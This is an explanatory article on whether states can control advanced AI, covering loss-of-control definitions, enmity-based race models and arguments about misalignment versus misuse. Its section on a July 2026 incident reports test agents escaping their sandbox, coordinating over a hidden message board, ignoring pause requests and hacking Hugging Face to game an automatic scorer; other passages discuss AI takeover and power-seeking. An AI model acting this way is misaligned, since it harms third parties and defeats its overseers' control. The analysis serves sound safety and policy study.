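# Control over advanced AI as a national interest in international competition

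## What does it mean for a state to control advanced AI?

In the context of international politics, advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose systems. A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, train these systems with vast amounts of data and computing power. The systems can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Governments want them for economic and military strength and fear what a rival might do with them, but researchers are unsure how reliably anyone can make them follow instructions.

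"Control" over advanced AI can refer to how a model behaves or to who possesses it. An engineer who says that a company has lost control of a model means that the model is doing things nobody asked for. A defence official who warns about losing control of AI may mean that a foreign power is about to get hold of it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, found American defence documents that use "loss of control" for an adversary's capture of a weapon, for stolen information and for mishaps in air combat. A state can have one kind of control and lack another, so it is useful to distinguish them.

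### Direction, possession and governance

Directing a system means setting its goals, correcting it when it goes wrong and stopping it when necessary. Controllability is how reliably people can do this. It differs from alignment, which means that the system pursues the objectives some party intends. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) treats alignment with the developer as sufficient for control but not necessary. A system with the wrong objectives might still do useful work if its operators watch it closely and limit what it can access. A state could therefore direct a system it has good reason to distrust, at least while these restraints work.

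To possess advanced AI, a state must have the model and be able to keep others from having it. A model is stored as weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, which anyone with access can copy like any other file. Running a large model also takes specialised chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares those chips to uranium in the nuclear age, because a state that controls the supply can decide who gets to build. A state can deny others AI in this way without having a good model of its own, but only if weights are kept secret, because a developer that publishes them, producing an open-weight model, cannot take them back.

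Governance concerns the companies that build AI. Most of the leading systems come from private firms, so a state that wants influence over them must use law, contracts, ownership or direct orders. California's Senate Bill 53, for instance, includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers should identify, respond to and report. Such a law binds the firm but does not itself change how the model behaves, and it cannot give engineers the technical ability to control a system.

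Suppose spies from one country copy the weights of a model from a company in another. The spies' government now has the model, but it has no authority over the company and knows less about how the company trained the model. The company's home government still governs the company and still has the model, but can no longer keep the model from its rival. If the model was hard to direct before the theft, it is presumably no easier to direct afterwards, since copying the weights does not improve the model's behaviour.

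### Why the stakes could be so high

Much of the strategic argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists, but one might arrive quickly because AI can help with AI research. Better systems speed up the work on their successors, which speed it up further. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take this possibility seriously and see its early stages in the use of AI coding agents. They also note the objection that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement, production and adoption, which take time.

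A state that reached superintelligence well ahead of the rest might gain a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this a "strategic monopoly" and distinguish it from a smaller lead that would let a state subdue its adversaries but leave nuclear deterrence intact. To gain a monopoly, the state would also have to overcome that deterrence, for example by finding every hidden submarine and mobile launcher or by building an impenetrable missile defence. Analysts disagree about whether AI could make this possible. The political scientist James Fearon, cited by Rendall and colleagues, argues that countermeasures could defeat such approaches even if the state had superintelligence, and other analysts expect espionage to erode any lead.

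International relations scholars use the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. For example, one government expands its AI programme because it fears falling behind. Its rival cannot tell whether the purpose is defensive, so it expands its own programme, which confirms the first government's fear. AI seems likely to make this problem worse, because outsiders can count missiles and aircraft far more easily than they can judge what a model can do. Two states looking at the same evidence may both conclude that they are ahead, or both conclude that they are about to be overtaken.

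### Five ways it could turn out

For a state thinking about a system of this importance, five outcomes are worth comparing.

| Outcome | What it means |
|---|---|
| Own control | The state can reliably direct the system for its own ends. |
| Rival control | A competing state can reliably direct the system for its own ends. |
| Shared control | Rival states direct the system jointly, or each can stop it from acting against the others. |
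| Loss of control | The system acts against the intentions of everyone responsible for it, and they cannot correct or stop it. |
| No such system | Nobody builds it, whether because of an agreement, sabotage or technical failure. |

Whether a state controls an advanced AI system depends mostly on whether it can direct what the system does. A government that holds the weights but cannot steer the system does not control it, however well it secures the weights. Governance also matters, because if a company can direct the system but the state cannot direct the company, the state's benefit depends on the company's cooperation.

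If a state loses control of an advanced AI, it does not much matter who built the system. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state endangers every other state if it loses control of its AI, and also if it keeps control of a highly capable one. A rival's project is therefore alarming whether or not the rival keeps control. Which outcome is worse for a state depends partly on enmity, meaning how bad it thinks its rival's success would be.

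A government can choose whether to race, hold back, interfere or negotiate, but each choice only makes some outcomes in the table more likely than others. For example, a state races to gain control for itself, but according to Rendall et al. it also risks its rival getting there first, the contest leading to war, and the hurry weakening safety work until nobody is in control. Sharing control or not building advanced AI avoids a race only if each side can trust the other or check what it is doing, and both are difficult.

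### Controllability comes in degrees

Definitions of "loss of control" differ on whether it can be reversed. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI allows that people might recover control after losing it, whereas the *International AI Safety Report*, a joint assessment by a large group of experts, reserves the term for cases with no clear path to regaining control. Stix and colleagues respond by grading events on severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). The lowest grade, a "deviation", causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. A "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

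Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, add that the answer depends on whose control is in question and at what level. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, a ministry could lose control of one automated process while the government keeps control of policy, or the ministry could be satisfied with a system that defeats the purposes of the people the ministry serves. People can also lose control without anything seizing power, because AI disrupts the things they depend on, and they think this can happen with AI far below superintelligence. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a related category, passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions because of competitive pressure or trust until the decisions become too complex to oversee.

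A "less controllable" AI system might be one that occasionally ignores an instruction or one that could kill everybody. The difference matters to a state weighing its options, because accepting the first is ordinary risk-taking with a new technology. Arguments about national interest go wrong when they treat either kind of system as if it were the other.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) gave the models it tested overall risk scores of 0.06 to 0.17, below the level it associates with enabling loss of control. Among the leading models, the more capable ones did not consistently score higher. Uuk and his co-authors graded the quality of 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including strategic deception and autonomous replication. They judged the case for loss of control "weakly plausible", but warn that this describes the strength of the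 evidence and should not be read as a low probability. The systems in those studies dated from mid-2025 or earlier. None of the experiments carried over convincingly from the laboratory to real deployment, but within a year agents in a laboratory test had broken into a real company.

### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could hack. The main model involved was an internal research model that the company never intended to release; GPT-5.6 Sol, from its regular line, was less involved. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, the company had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent, a running copy of a model with its own task and tools, had to exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI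 intended the agents to work separately and without open access to the internet.

Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of them had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents stuck on these tasks did most of what followed. They found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal service, got onto the internet, and collected exposed login credentials there. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They ran code on 41 of its servers, took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

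The best figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside inquiry by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, with a researcher from Redwood Research. It found that roughly 1,200 agents were on the unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI's report gave no total, but the company confirmed METR's figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

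The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had quickly worked out how to produce the hidden codes by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject a code obtained in the wrong way. Many noted in that reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but carried on. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check they were trying to beat, so the attack did not help them.

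Discovery took a while. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to the same behaviour, and the on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in without knowing who was behind it. On 19 July, an alert about activity inside OpenAI's own systems started an investigation, which on 20 July connected that activity to the break-in. OpenAI stopped the tests, locked away the weights of the models involved and, by 25 July, had halted all training and use of the main model.

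OpenAI possessed these models throughout but for some days did not direct them. A government that had seized or stolen them would have had the same difficulty, and would probably have known less about where to look. Possession helped in the end, because a company that holds the weights can lock them up. On the scale that Stix and his co-authors propose, the episode looks like a deviation, because it did real harm to a third party but OpenAI contained it once it understood what was happening. As for governance, METR took no payment but worked by agreement with OpenAI, which set the dates under review and could remove non-public information. A government relying on these reports would know a great deal, but on terms that the company had helped to set.

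The agents were formidable hackers but not superintelligent. They misread their own test, got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause, and OpenAI remarks that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence". Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the inquiry, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they worked hard to deceive the scorer. OpenAI also reports, from its own later test, that the tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under the settings of its public product.

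The inquiry did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A government therefore cannot infer from the incident whether people could stop a far more capable system, and OpenAI's success in stopping this one is weak reassurance. The worrying evidence is that OpenAI found complex cheating became more common over the course of a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded the cheating.

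## Could a state rationally prefer an AI that nobody controls to one its rival controls?

A state could rationally prefer an uncontrolled AI to one its rival controls if it expected the uncontrolled AI to do only limited harm. If the state expected that AI to kill the state's own people, the preference would be rational only if the state thought life under the rival was worse than extinction. "Rational" is used here in the narrow sense of decision theory, meaning that a state has consistent preferences and picks the option that best serves them, given what it believes. A preference can be rational in this sense and still be foolish or cruel. It is more useful to ask whether the beliefs behind the preference are sound, such as the belief that a rival's rule would never end.

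Governments seldom face this choice directly. More often they must decide whether to risk losing control of an AI for a chance of winning the competition. A state may accept a large risk of the outcome it likes least, so one that takes this risk does not necessarily prefer an uncontrolled AI to one its rival controls.

### A scale for enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assigns values to the ranked outcomes in a model where several teams race to build the first powerful AI. A team gets 1 if it builds a successful system first, and every team gets 0 if there is an AI disaster. If another team succeeds first, a losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the winner. A team with enmity 0 does not care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The scale works equally well for states, with a state's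 own control at 1 and a catastrophic loss of control at 0.

The numbers measure attitudes to risk. If a state's enmity is 0.8, rival control is worth 0.2 to it, so it would be indifferent between certain rival control and a bet with a 20% chance of controlling the AI itself and an 80% chance of disaster. A government that would refuse that bet has an enmity below 0.8. Enmity also depends on the rival, since a state might fear one foreign government's dominance far more than another's.

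Enmity can in principle exceed 1. Armstrong and colleagues note that this would describe teams that hate each other so much that they prefer a disaster to the other's triumph, but they do not analyze this case. Unlike a state that merely takes big risks, such a state would release an uncontrollable system even with no chance of winning, if doing so stopped its rival. It would also want the rival's safety research to fail.

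When enmity is below 1, a state that is going to lose should want the winner to keep control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues favour joint research on AI safety partly because it would make the first state to deploy superintelligence more likely to know how to align it. A government that helped a likely winner with safety research would be acting as if its enmity were below 1, however hostile its leaders sounded in public. Refusing to help would be much weaker evidence about its enmity, because safety techniques can also make a rival's systems more useful.

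A state might have an enmity above 1 if it cared only about its relative position. Neither side is ahead after a disaster, so a state that cared only about not being behind would prefer a disaster to its rival winning. Hendrycks and colleagues do describe states as trying to preserve their relative power, but they think the motive is security, and a disaster that ruined both sides equally would not make a state safer.

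### "Better dead than Red"

Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" when they discuss how much danger officials might accept in an AI race. They take it to mean that people thought losing to an adversary was worse than *risking* nuclear war. This is a weaker claim than the literal one, that death is better than communist rule. Someone who would much rather live under communism than die could accept the weaker claim, since people risk death every day for things they value less than their lives, such as getting to work on time.

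They expect similar reasoning about AI to push some officials towards tolerating a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative is falling behind. They think this would be a terrible mistake, and call it "global Russian roulette" when several powers do it at once. They also think loss of control would be highly likely if people launched fully autonomous AI research at full speed, with AI systems designing their own successors.

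Officials might accept some risk of losing control of an AI even if they considered that outcome worse than a rival's victory. Their decision would depend on how likely they were to win and how much they feared defeat.

### The laggard's gamble

A simple example shows how far this can go. Its set-up and figures are invented, but its scale is that of Armstrong et al.

Suppose a state is behind and is sure that its rival, if left alone, will finish first and keep control of its AI. If the state concedes, it gets 1 − *e*. If it races, it has a chance *a* of winning with its own system under control, which is worth 1. It also has a chance *p* of losing control of its own system, which is worth 0. Otherwise the rival wins anyway. The expected value of racing is therefore:

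*a* + (1 − *a* − *p*)(1 − *e*)

Compared with conceding, the state gains *e* if it wins and loses 1 − *e* if it causes a disaster. Racing is the better bet when *a* × *e* is greater than *p* × (1 − *e*), which is the same as:

*p*/*a* < *e*/(1 − *e*)

At an enmity of 0.8, the right-hand side is 4, so the state would accept up to a 40% risk of ruin for a 10% chance of winning. It ranks ruin last, but accepts this risk because it thinks it would already lose four-fifths of what is at stake if it were defeated.

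The result is very sensitive to enmity near the top of the scale. The ratio is 1 at an enmity of 0.5, but 9 at 0.9 and 19 at 0.95. No government can measure its fear of a rival that finely, so two advisers who agree about all the technical odds could reach opposite conclusions because one fears the rival slightly more. At an enmity of exactly 1, any chance of winning justifies any risk, and above 1 the risk can be justified even with no chance of winning.

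So far the rival has been certain to keep control of its AI, which no real laggard could assume. In the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, the winner succeeds with a probability *s*, which is its level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. Conceding is then worth only *s*(1 − *e*), because a rival's disaster ruins the state that conceded too. If the rival is just as careful whether or not the laggard races, the condition for racing becomes:

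*p*/*a* < [1 − *s*(1 − *e*)] / [*s*(1 − *e*)]

The table gives the largest risk of losing control of its own system that a state would accept for a 10% chance of winning.

| Enmity | Rival is certain to keep control | Rival has a 50% chance of keeping control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.5% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 90% |

A state that doubts its rival's safety will find the gamble more attractive at every level of enmity. With no enmity, it would run no extra risk to beat a safe rival but would accept a 10% risk to beat a careless one. Two governments that bore each other no ill will could therefore still race if each thought the other was likely to lose control.

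But a rival will probably become less careful if another state races it. Take a state with an enmity of 0.8 whose rival, left alone, would have a 90% chance of keeping control of its AI. If racing did not affect the rival, a 10% chance of winning would justify a risk of up to about 46%. If racing made the rival hurry and cut its chance of keeping control to 50%, the limit would fall to 10%, because the rival would still be likely to win and its win would be much more dangerous.

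Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think this kind of reaction is likely. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the most competent people at every cognitive task.) In their view, a state that races makes its opponent more likely to race, partly by convincing it that mutual restraint is hopeless. They take no position on what a state should do if its opponent were certain to race regardless, because they do not think any state is in that situation.

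Their payoff table gives 0 to a state that holds back while its opponent races and 1 to each state when both race, so conceding is the worst result. In a footnote, they say that human extinction may be substantially worse than an adversary's decisive advantage, which would weaken the case for racing further, but they then set the point aside. Models that work out how a race ends when both sides reason this way take each state's ranking of these outcomes as an input, so they cannot be used to decide what that ranking should be.

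### Could rival control be the worse outcome?

The best reason to fear a rival's success is that its rule might be permanent, whereas a country that loses an ordinary war can hope to recover. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI-driven surveillance might enable an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police officers and clerks who might refuse an order. A government with obedient AI would need fewer of them and could watch the rest closely. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the most common fear among people who want to race is that an authoritarian state would gain lasting world domination, abolish free elections and spread human-rights abuses.

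Permanence alone does not make an outcome worse than death, though. Enmity would exceed 1 only if life under the rival were so bad that most people would be better off dead. If the rival intends genocide, that may be true for its victims, who would die either way. This is much less plausible for a rival that wants obedience, territory or trade on its own terms.

Another argument is that the qualities that make AI safe for its owner can make it dangerous to everybody else. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes a trade-off in which better alignment tends to lower the risk of an AI takeover but raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Very capable AI that does not share its operators' goals might take power from humanity, whereas AI that does share them will help its operators with whatever they want, including conquest. A would-be dictator needs a system that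 follows a long plan to the end, which a misaligned one would not do. On this view, a state that is behind in AI has some reason to hope that its rival's alignment research goes badly.

They build on the work of the philosopher Simon Friederich, who argues that people with a near-monopoly on aligned AGI could have far more power than any present technology gives anyone. Friederich suggests that liberal democracies should aim for "symbiosis" with AI instead of obedience. The AI would have enough independence to stop any individual from taking it over, much as a constitutional court is supposed to resist the government of the day.

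Friederich's idea gives a state a good reason to prefer some AI that nobody commands, but that differs from preferring a loss of control. The builders of a symbiotic system would have made it independent on purpose and chosen its goals with human welfare in mind. When a state loses control by accident, its engineers have tried to build an obedient system and failed. Nobody has chosen the resulting goals for their decency, so a lagging state that welcomes its rival's failure is hoping for benefits that depend on careful design.

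The trade-off between misalignment and misuse is a matter of degree. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a system can be partly aligned, and that it matters whether it keeps up with its operators' changing goals. A system might share its operators' goals at first but fail to follow when those goals change. That would make it less useful for a long campaign of domination, but its mild disagreement might also grow into outright misalignment. A partly aligned system could even pose both dangers, if it was obedient enough to carry out one catastrophic order and independent enough to seize power later.

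A rival's AI might refuse to commit abuses. Some researchers think that a highly capable agent with the goal of resisting misuse would usually succeed. That goal would be hard to keep in place, however, if the rival government wanted it removed. The same researchers report that a small amount of further training can undo the safety training of current models, and a government that controls the developers could order them to do it. A system that accepts correction will accept it from bad people as well as good ones. Its refusal may stop an ordinary user but do little to stop a state that holds the model's weights.

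If the refusals were impossible to remove, the AI's other goals would presumably be just as hard to change. Its owners could not turn it towards evil, but they might also be unable to correct its mistakes, which would be a different problem for the state.

The uncontrolled system might also be only mildly harmful. An AI that runs on habits suited to particular situations may have less drive to accumulate power than one that plans coherently towards a single aim. The same may be true of an AI with limited goals that it can finish. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider both possibilities and accept that some misaligned systems might pose a comparatively low risk of takeover, but they want evidence from complex environments before anyone relies on this. They also think a system that runs on habits could still seek power if training had rewarded power-seeking habits.

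Rendall and colleagues report a more hopeful suggestion, that superintelligence would discover the values people would hold if they were impartial and ideally rational. This depends on the disputed philosophical claim that all sufficiently intelligent beings would converge on the same moral insights. Rendall and colleagues add that an AI might understand those values and still not act on them.

These possibilities matter because a state can prefer an uncontrolled AI without having an enmity above 1. Suppose again that rival control is worth 0.2 to the state, and that an uncontrolled system would turn out to be either tolerable, worth 0.5, or disastrous, worth 0. The state should then prefer the uncontrolled system if it thinks the chance of a tolerable result is above 40%, and this preference would come more from optimism about the system than from hatred of the rival.

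For AI of roughly today's abilities, that optimism may be reasonable. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were mostly trying to find out how an automatic scorer worked. A hostile government that fully controlled the same agents might have chosen a target whose loss would have hurt many more people. A state could sensibly prefer the first kind of incident to the second. It would need much stronger evidence to prefer an uncontrolled superintelligence to one its rival controls, because people might have no second chance to regain control.

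### Why losing control may still be worse

A state that loses control of a superintelligence has no more reason than any other state to expect the AI to spare it. Rendall and colleagues stress that the AI would not have to hate people to harm them. It might do so as a by-product, for example by using resources they need, and almost any goal would give it some reason to gather power and prevent people from switching it off.

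A victorious government would at least be made up of humans, who need food, clean air and a moderate climate just as the people they defeated do, and some of them may have scruples. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung similarly argue that people can flourish only in very specific conditions, so most of the goals an AI might have would be bad for them. But human control offers only limited reassurance, because rulers have kept their subjects alive partly for their labour, and a conqueror whose machines did all the work would no longer need it.

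Researchers disagree about how likely an uncontrolled AI is to be that dangerous. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large threat to humanity's existence or that it poses none. A state would be going beyond this evidence if it counted on a mild outcome or assumed that extinction was certain.

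A state under foreign domination may eventually recover, which is impossible after extinction. The countries of eastern Europe regained their independence after more than four decades of Soviet domination following the Second World War. AI might make such a recovery less likely, for the same reasons that permanent rule is so frightening, but even a moderate chance of recovery has a large effect on how a state ranks the outcomes. Suppose a state values a disaster at 0, permanent subjugation at −0.2, and subjugation followed by eventual recovery at 0.6. A one-in-four chance of recovery raises the expected value of subjugation to 0, the same as a disaster. The state's enmity exceeds 1 only if it thinks recovery is less likely than that.

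To prefer an AI that nobody controls, a state would have to be very confident that its rival's control would last into the distant future. The rival's government would have to hold together, with no serious split at the top, and its AI would have to remain obedient through many generations of improvement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that dangerous misalignment might appear only in later, more powerful systems, after the first ones have behaved well. If so, the rival's rule over a defeated country would be less secure than it looked, but it might end in the same loss of control over AI that the country had hoped to avoid by conceding.

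The rival might also win the race without dominating anyone. They point out that a winner without a decisive advantage cannot subdue all the losers together, and that the losers may catch up in time. They doubt that a slightly better AI would provide such an advantage. If AI progress were a staircase, a state on step 30 might overwhelm a rival on step 15 but have no decisive advantage over one on step 29.

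Getting that far ahead could be difficult. Some research suggests that the returns to extra computing power and data are diminishing, so each advance at the frontier takes more resources than catching up does. A competitor can also train its own model on the leading model's answers or steal its weights. In 2025, people generally placed AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where level five means withstanding the most serious efforts of well-resourced states. States that feared being left behind might also resort to sabotage.

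A state would then have to turn its technological lead into military power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a study of earlier general-purpose technologies for the view that a state is rather unlikely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance. Wars may still depend on having large numbers of drones and other weapons, and robotics has moved more slowly than software. Nuclear deterrence would be a further obstacle, if James Fearon is right about countermeasures. In his chapter for a 2025 collection from the research organisation RAND, Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define an intelligence that people cannot currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable.

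An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly designs ever better AI, is the obvious way around most of these obstacles. A lead of months might then put a state many steps ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that a state gains a decisive advantage only if it keeps control of its AI, and that such rapid progress makes losing control more likely. This is a good reason to doubt that the rival will end up dominating everyone, but it should not much reassure a state that is behind, since loss of control would be a disaster for that state too.

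They acknowledge that none of these considerations is conclusive, and the historical ones depend on AI resembling earlier technologies. But even doubt about whether a lead would be decisive can change how much risk a state should accept. If a state's enmity is 0.9 when its rival's lead would be decisive and 0.3 when it would not, and it thinks the two equally likely, its overall enmity is 0.6. A 10% chance of winning would then justify up to a 15% risk of ruin, compared with 90% if the rival's lead were certain to be decisive. The state's own victory might not be decisive either, which makes the gamble even less attractive.

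### Would leaders and citizens agree?

Leaders have more to lose from a foreign victory than most of the people they govern. A conquered country's president would probably lose office and might lose freedom or life, while many citizens would carry on under new rulers. Extinction would kill them all. Leaders may therefore see rival control as closer to disaster than citizens do. If a leader's enmity is 0.9 and a citizen's is 0.5, the leader would accept up to a 90% risk of disaster for a 10% chance of winning, and the citizen would accept up to a 10% risk for the same chance.

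The answer also depends on what a leader means by "the nation". A leader who means an independent state may think conquest and extinction are equally bad, because the state disappears in both, but one who means the people who live there should think extinction is far worse, because people can survive conquest.

Citizens would also disagree among themselves. Members of a minority that the rival persecutes might fear defeat more than a leader who could escape abroad, and people who already live under a harsh dictatorship might expect defeat to change little. Some would value their own side's victory less than others. Rendall and colleagues note that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that any human could be trusted with so much power.

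A citizen who shares these worries would value control by her own state at less than 1. If she values it at 0.7 and rival control at 0.5, a 10% chance of winning justifies at most a 4% risk of disaster. Her leaders may expect to direct the AI themselves and so value victory much more highly. She may also have little opportunity to object, because a race gives those running it a reason to keep their work secret, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe.

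## How much risk of losing control will a state accept to stay ahead?

A state may accept a large risk of losing control of its AI to stay ahead, even if it thinks losing control would be far worse than defeat. It may do so mainly because its own caution gives it little protection from a rival that races. Formal models of AI races show how this happens and what might change the state's decision. The percentages in these models depend on invented assumptions, so they are more useful for comparing situations than for predicting what a government will do.

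In these models, each side chooses its best response to the other's choice. The choices form a Nash equilibrium when neither side could do better by changing only its own.

### Cutting corners to win

Armstrong and colleagues, who devised the enmity scale, also worked out how much safety competing teams would give up. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI avoids a disaster. A team with capability 0.7 and safety level 0.5 scores 0.2, so it loses to a team with capability 0.6 and safety level 0.3, which scores 0.3.

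Teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, μ. A team can gain at most one point by skimping on safety, so when μ is large, capability matters more than recklessness.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues think this resembles real AI research, in which organisations know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. If a team cuts its safety slightly, it becomes more likely to win, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting another team win, where *e* is its enmity. But if it was going to win anyway, it has only made its own AI more dangerous. With *n* teams, the gain and the loss balance when:

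*s* = μ/(*en*)

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams that can skimp on safety to build advanced AI first. Enmity measures how bad each team considers a rival's win, from 0 (as good as its own) to 1 (as bad as a disaster), and μ measures how much capability matters relative to skimping on safety in determining the winner. If teams don't know their own or each other's capability, they all take full precautions when μ is at least the number of teams multiplied by enmity. With two teams and μ = 1, the risk of disaster is 50% at an enmity of 1 and zero at 0.5. With five teams, those risks rise to 80% and 60%.

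### Does it help to know how far ahead a rival is?

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', the weak teams take the biggest risks, because they will probably lose unless they neglect safety. A strong team can be careful and still have a good chance of winning. In the example above with two teams, a team of capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*e* + 1), so the weakest possible team takes no precautions.

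If both teams know each other's capabilities, the size of the lead matters. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 0.8. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the laggard could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.3, which would give the laggard almost a 30% chance of success. Conceding would be worth only 0.1 to the laggard, so it would choose the lower safety level and overtake. The leader therefore has to lower its own safety level until the laggard no longer gains by overtaking. The leader can stay ahead with a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, which here is 0.25 and means a 75% risk of disaster.

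These are the risks that the formulas give for two teams with μ = 1:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

The risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Whether it is more dangerous for each team to know only its own capability or for all capabilities to be public depends on the enmity between the teams and on how much capability matters (μ). If μ is 2 and enmity is 1, the risk is 0% when teams know nothing, 33% when capabilities are private and 42% when they are public. When capabilities are private, the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak, which is less likely when capabilities vary widely. When they are public, two strong teams can also be reckless if their capabilities are close.

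Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. In its model, a state with a lead is more likely to win, and how much more likely depends on the race's decisiveness, *m*. If *m* is 0, each side has an even chance whatever it does. As *m* grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 (after subtracting safety) gives about a 65% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives about 95%. Decisiveness in this sense is different from a decisive advantage, which concerns what the winner can do after the race.

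Allowing for luck changes the conclusion about information. In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge when *m* is above 6 and safer when it is below 6. As luck matters more, close rivals gain less from cutting corners, so they quickly become more careful, while a state that knows only that it is weak changes its behaviour more slowly. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge, but governments can hardly choose to know nothing about their own programmes.

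A government deciding whether to reveal its progress would therefore need to know how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, for example, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 scientists had narrowed the range considerably. So openness could make a race safer in its early years but more dangerous near the end.

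Their historical evidence is thin. They use the missile race of the late 1950s as a case of private information. The Soviet Union exaggerated its strength, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. This case shows that a state sped up because it thought it was behind, but not that it took less care over safety. They also offer only one case for each combination of public or private information and a large or small gap.

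In the basic model, only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If the loser's system can cause one too, each state's own caution protects it less, so both take fewer precautions. For states that don't know any state's capability, including their own, and have an enmity of 1, safety falls by half when both systems contribute equally to the risk. A model in which either system can cause a disaster may be more realistic for AI, since a state about to lose the race could still lose control of the system it has built.

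Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens if autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do. A democracy would then take more risks against an autocracy than against another democracy. They base their assumption about autocracies on evidence that democracies take more care to reduce military casualties. But an autocrat who accepts heavy losses among soldiers might still fear dying in a disaster.

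### Racing or pausing

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats states as choosing between racing and pausing, rather than picking a point on a sliding scale of safety. It argues that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest. The paper is a preprint from May 2026 and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be developed safely.

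The model uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Δ | The capability gap, or how far the frontrunner leads in such things as computing power and research. Equal rivals have a gap of 0. |
| *W* | The winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does equally well) to 1 (the winner takes all). |
| *C* | The cost of losing control, compared with the benefit of a safe win, which counts as 1. It can be greater than 1. |
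| σ | Uncertainty. The higher it is, the less a lead in capability settles who wins. |
| *s* | Safety. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. |

A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, and −*C* if there is a catastrophe. If *r* is the rival's safety level, the state's expected payoff is:

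(chance of winning) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + (chance of losing) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*]

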